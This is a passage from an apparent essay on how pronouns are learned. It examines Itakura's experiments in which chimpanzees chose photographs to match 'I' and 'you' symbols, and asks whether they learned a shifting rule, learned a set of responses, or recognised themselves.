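| chimpanzee | "you" | experimenter |
| experimenter | "you" | chimpanzee |

Each symbol goes with each photograph once, and so does each key. A chimpanzee who treated "I" as her name would be wrong whenever the experimenter pressed the key, and one who looked only at the key would be wrong just as often. To choose correctly, she had to combine the symbol and the key, as the neural networks did when they learned "me" and "you".

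Itakura reports that she learned to do this and still chose correctly when a different experimenter took over. She also succeeded when her partner and a bystander changed places mid-session, so that the person who had been "you" became "he" or "she". He concludes that she understood how the pronouns shift. His summary gives no trial numbers or percentages, so it doesn't show how long she took to learn the rule or how often she made mistakes.

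Those numbers matter most for the changes of partner. She had probably learned a rule about speech roles if she was right on the first trial after a change, but if she needed a dozen trials, she might have learned a new set of answers for the new arrangement.

### Did she learn a rule or a set of responses?

Terrace's 1985 article describes how Thompson and Church explained about 14,000 of Lana's symbol sequences without supposing that she knew any grammar. In their account, she had learned to pair certain symbols with rewards and to choose one of six stock sequences depending on the circumstances. For example, she began with "Please machine give" if she could see the food in the machine, and with "Please put into machine" if the machine was empty.

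Itakura's chimpanzee could have learned the four rows of the table in the same way, as four separate responses. Her success with a new experimenter counts against the simplest version of this, because she had to choose a different person's photograph. But she could have succeeded with a slightly more general habit of touching one particular picture, which happened to be of her, in the first and last rows, and touching whichever picture was not that one in the other two. If her own picture was always one of the two choices, this would work with any experimenter.

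The swap could rule out this habit, depending on which photographs the chimpanzee was shown. Suppose she presses her key, the symbol is "you", and the two photographs show her partner and the bystander. Her own photograph isn't one of the options, so she can't rely on avoiding it and has to know which of the two people is now her partner. Itakura doesn't say which wrong photograph appeared with the right one, so it is unclear whether the chimpanzee ever faced this choice.

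The experimenter might also have given away the answer by glancing at the right photograph. Chimpanzees can match symbols with pictures without such cues. In *A Longitudinal Assessment of Vocabulary Retention in Symbol-Competent Chimpanzees*, Beran and Heimbauer (2015) tested trained chimpanzees every year for a decade while the experimenter couldn't see the screen, and the animals still remembered many of their symbols. Itakura doesn't mention a similar precaution when testing the pronouns.

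Even if the chimpanzee did learn the rule, she learned it differently from a child. She could see who counted as the speaker from the lit key, whereas Lily has to work this out at breakfast. She also learned through rewarded practice in both roles, not by watching two other individuals talk, so her success doesn't show that observation is enough. And she never chose the word "I", because the computer displayed a pronoun and she found the right picture. A child who wants juice has to find the word herself.

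### Did she know the photograph was of her?

Someone who thinks self-awareness must come first could argue that the chimpanzee relied on it from the start. To choose her own photograph after pressing the key, she had to recognize that the individual who had just pressed it was the one in the picture. Children may find this connection harder than learning the pronoun, since most of the toddlers in Edison's study used first-person pronouns before they could pick out their own photograph.

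But training could have taught her to choose the picture without recognising it. If Itakura had replaced her photograph throughout with one of a chimpanzee she had never met, she might have learned to touch it just as reliably, because that choice brought a reward. If she learned her own picture this way, she would be rather like one of Anscombe's "A"-users, applying a symbol by the right rule without realising that the individual it picks out is herself. She wouldn't need to know that she had pressed the key, since she could see which of the two keys had lit up.

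Neither possibility supports the view that a self-concept must come first. If she didn't recognise herself, she followed a shifting rule without the kind of self-awareness that view requires. If she did, she already had some self-awareness when the training began, and the experiment can't show whether she needed it. Defenders of the view can reply that choosing photographs isn't the same as knowingly referring to oneself, but then her success isn't evidence for their view either.

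Another of Itakura's experiments is better evidence that a chimpanzee's symbol for herself can be more than a label for a picture. Itakura fed a female chimpanzee called Ai, a male called Akira and an orangutan, each from a bowl of a different colour. Ai soon begged only when she saw the green bowl, which was hers. When Itakura offered her peanuts in two bowls at once, she always emptied the green one first, although she could have both. She attacked Akira when Itakura fed him from the green bowl.

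Itakura then showed Ai pictures of the bowls and had her answer with the letters that stood for individuals. From the first trial she gave the right letter for each bowl, including her own letter for the green one, although nobody had trained her to match them. She had connected her letter with the food she expected to get as well as with a photograph. That is closer to what Perry gained in the supermarket, because the letter was linked to something Ai acted on for her own sake. But her letter was a name, like "Dances With Wolves", and would have been the right answer whoever gave it.
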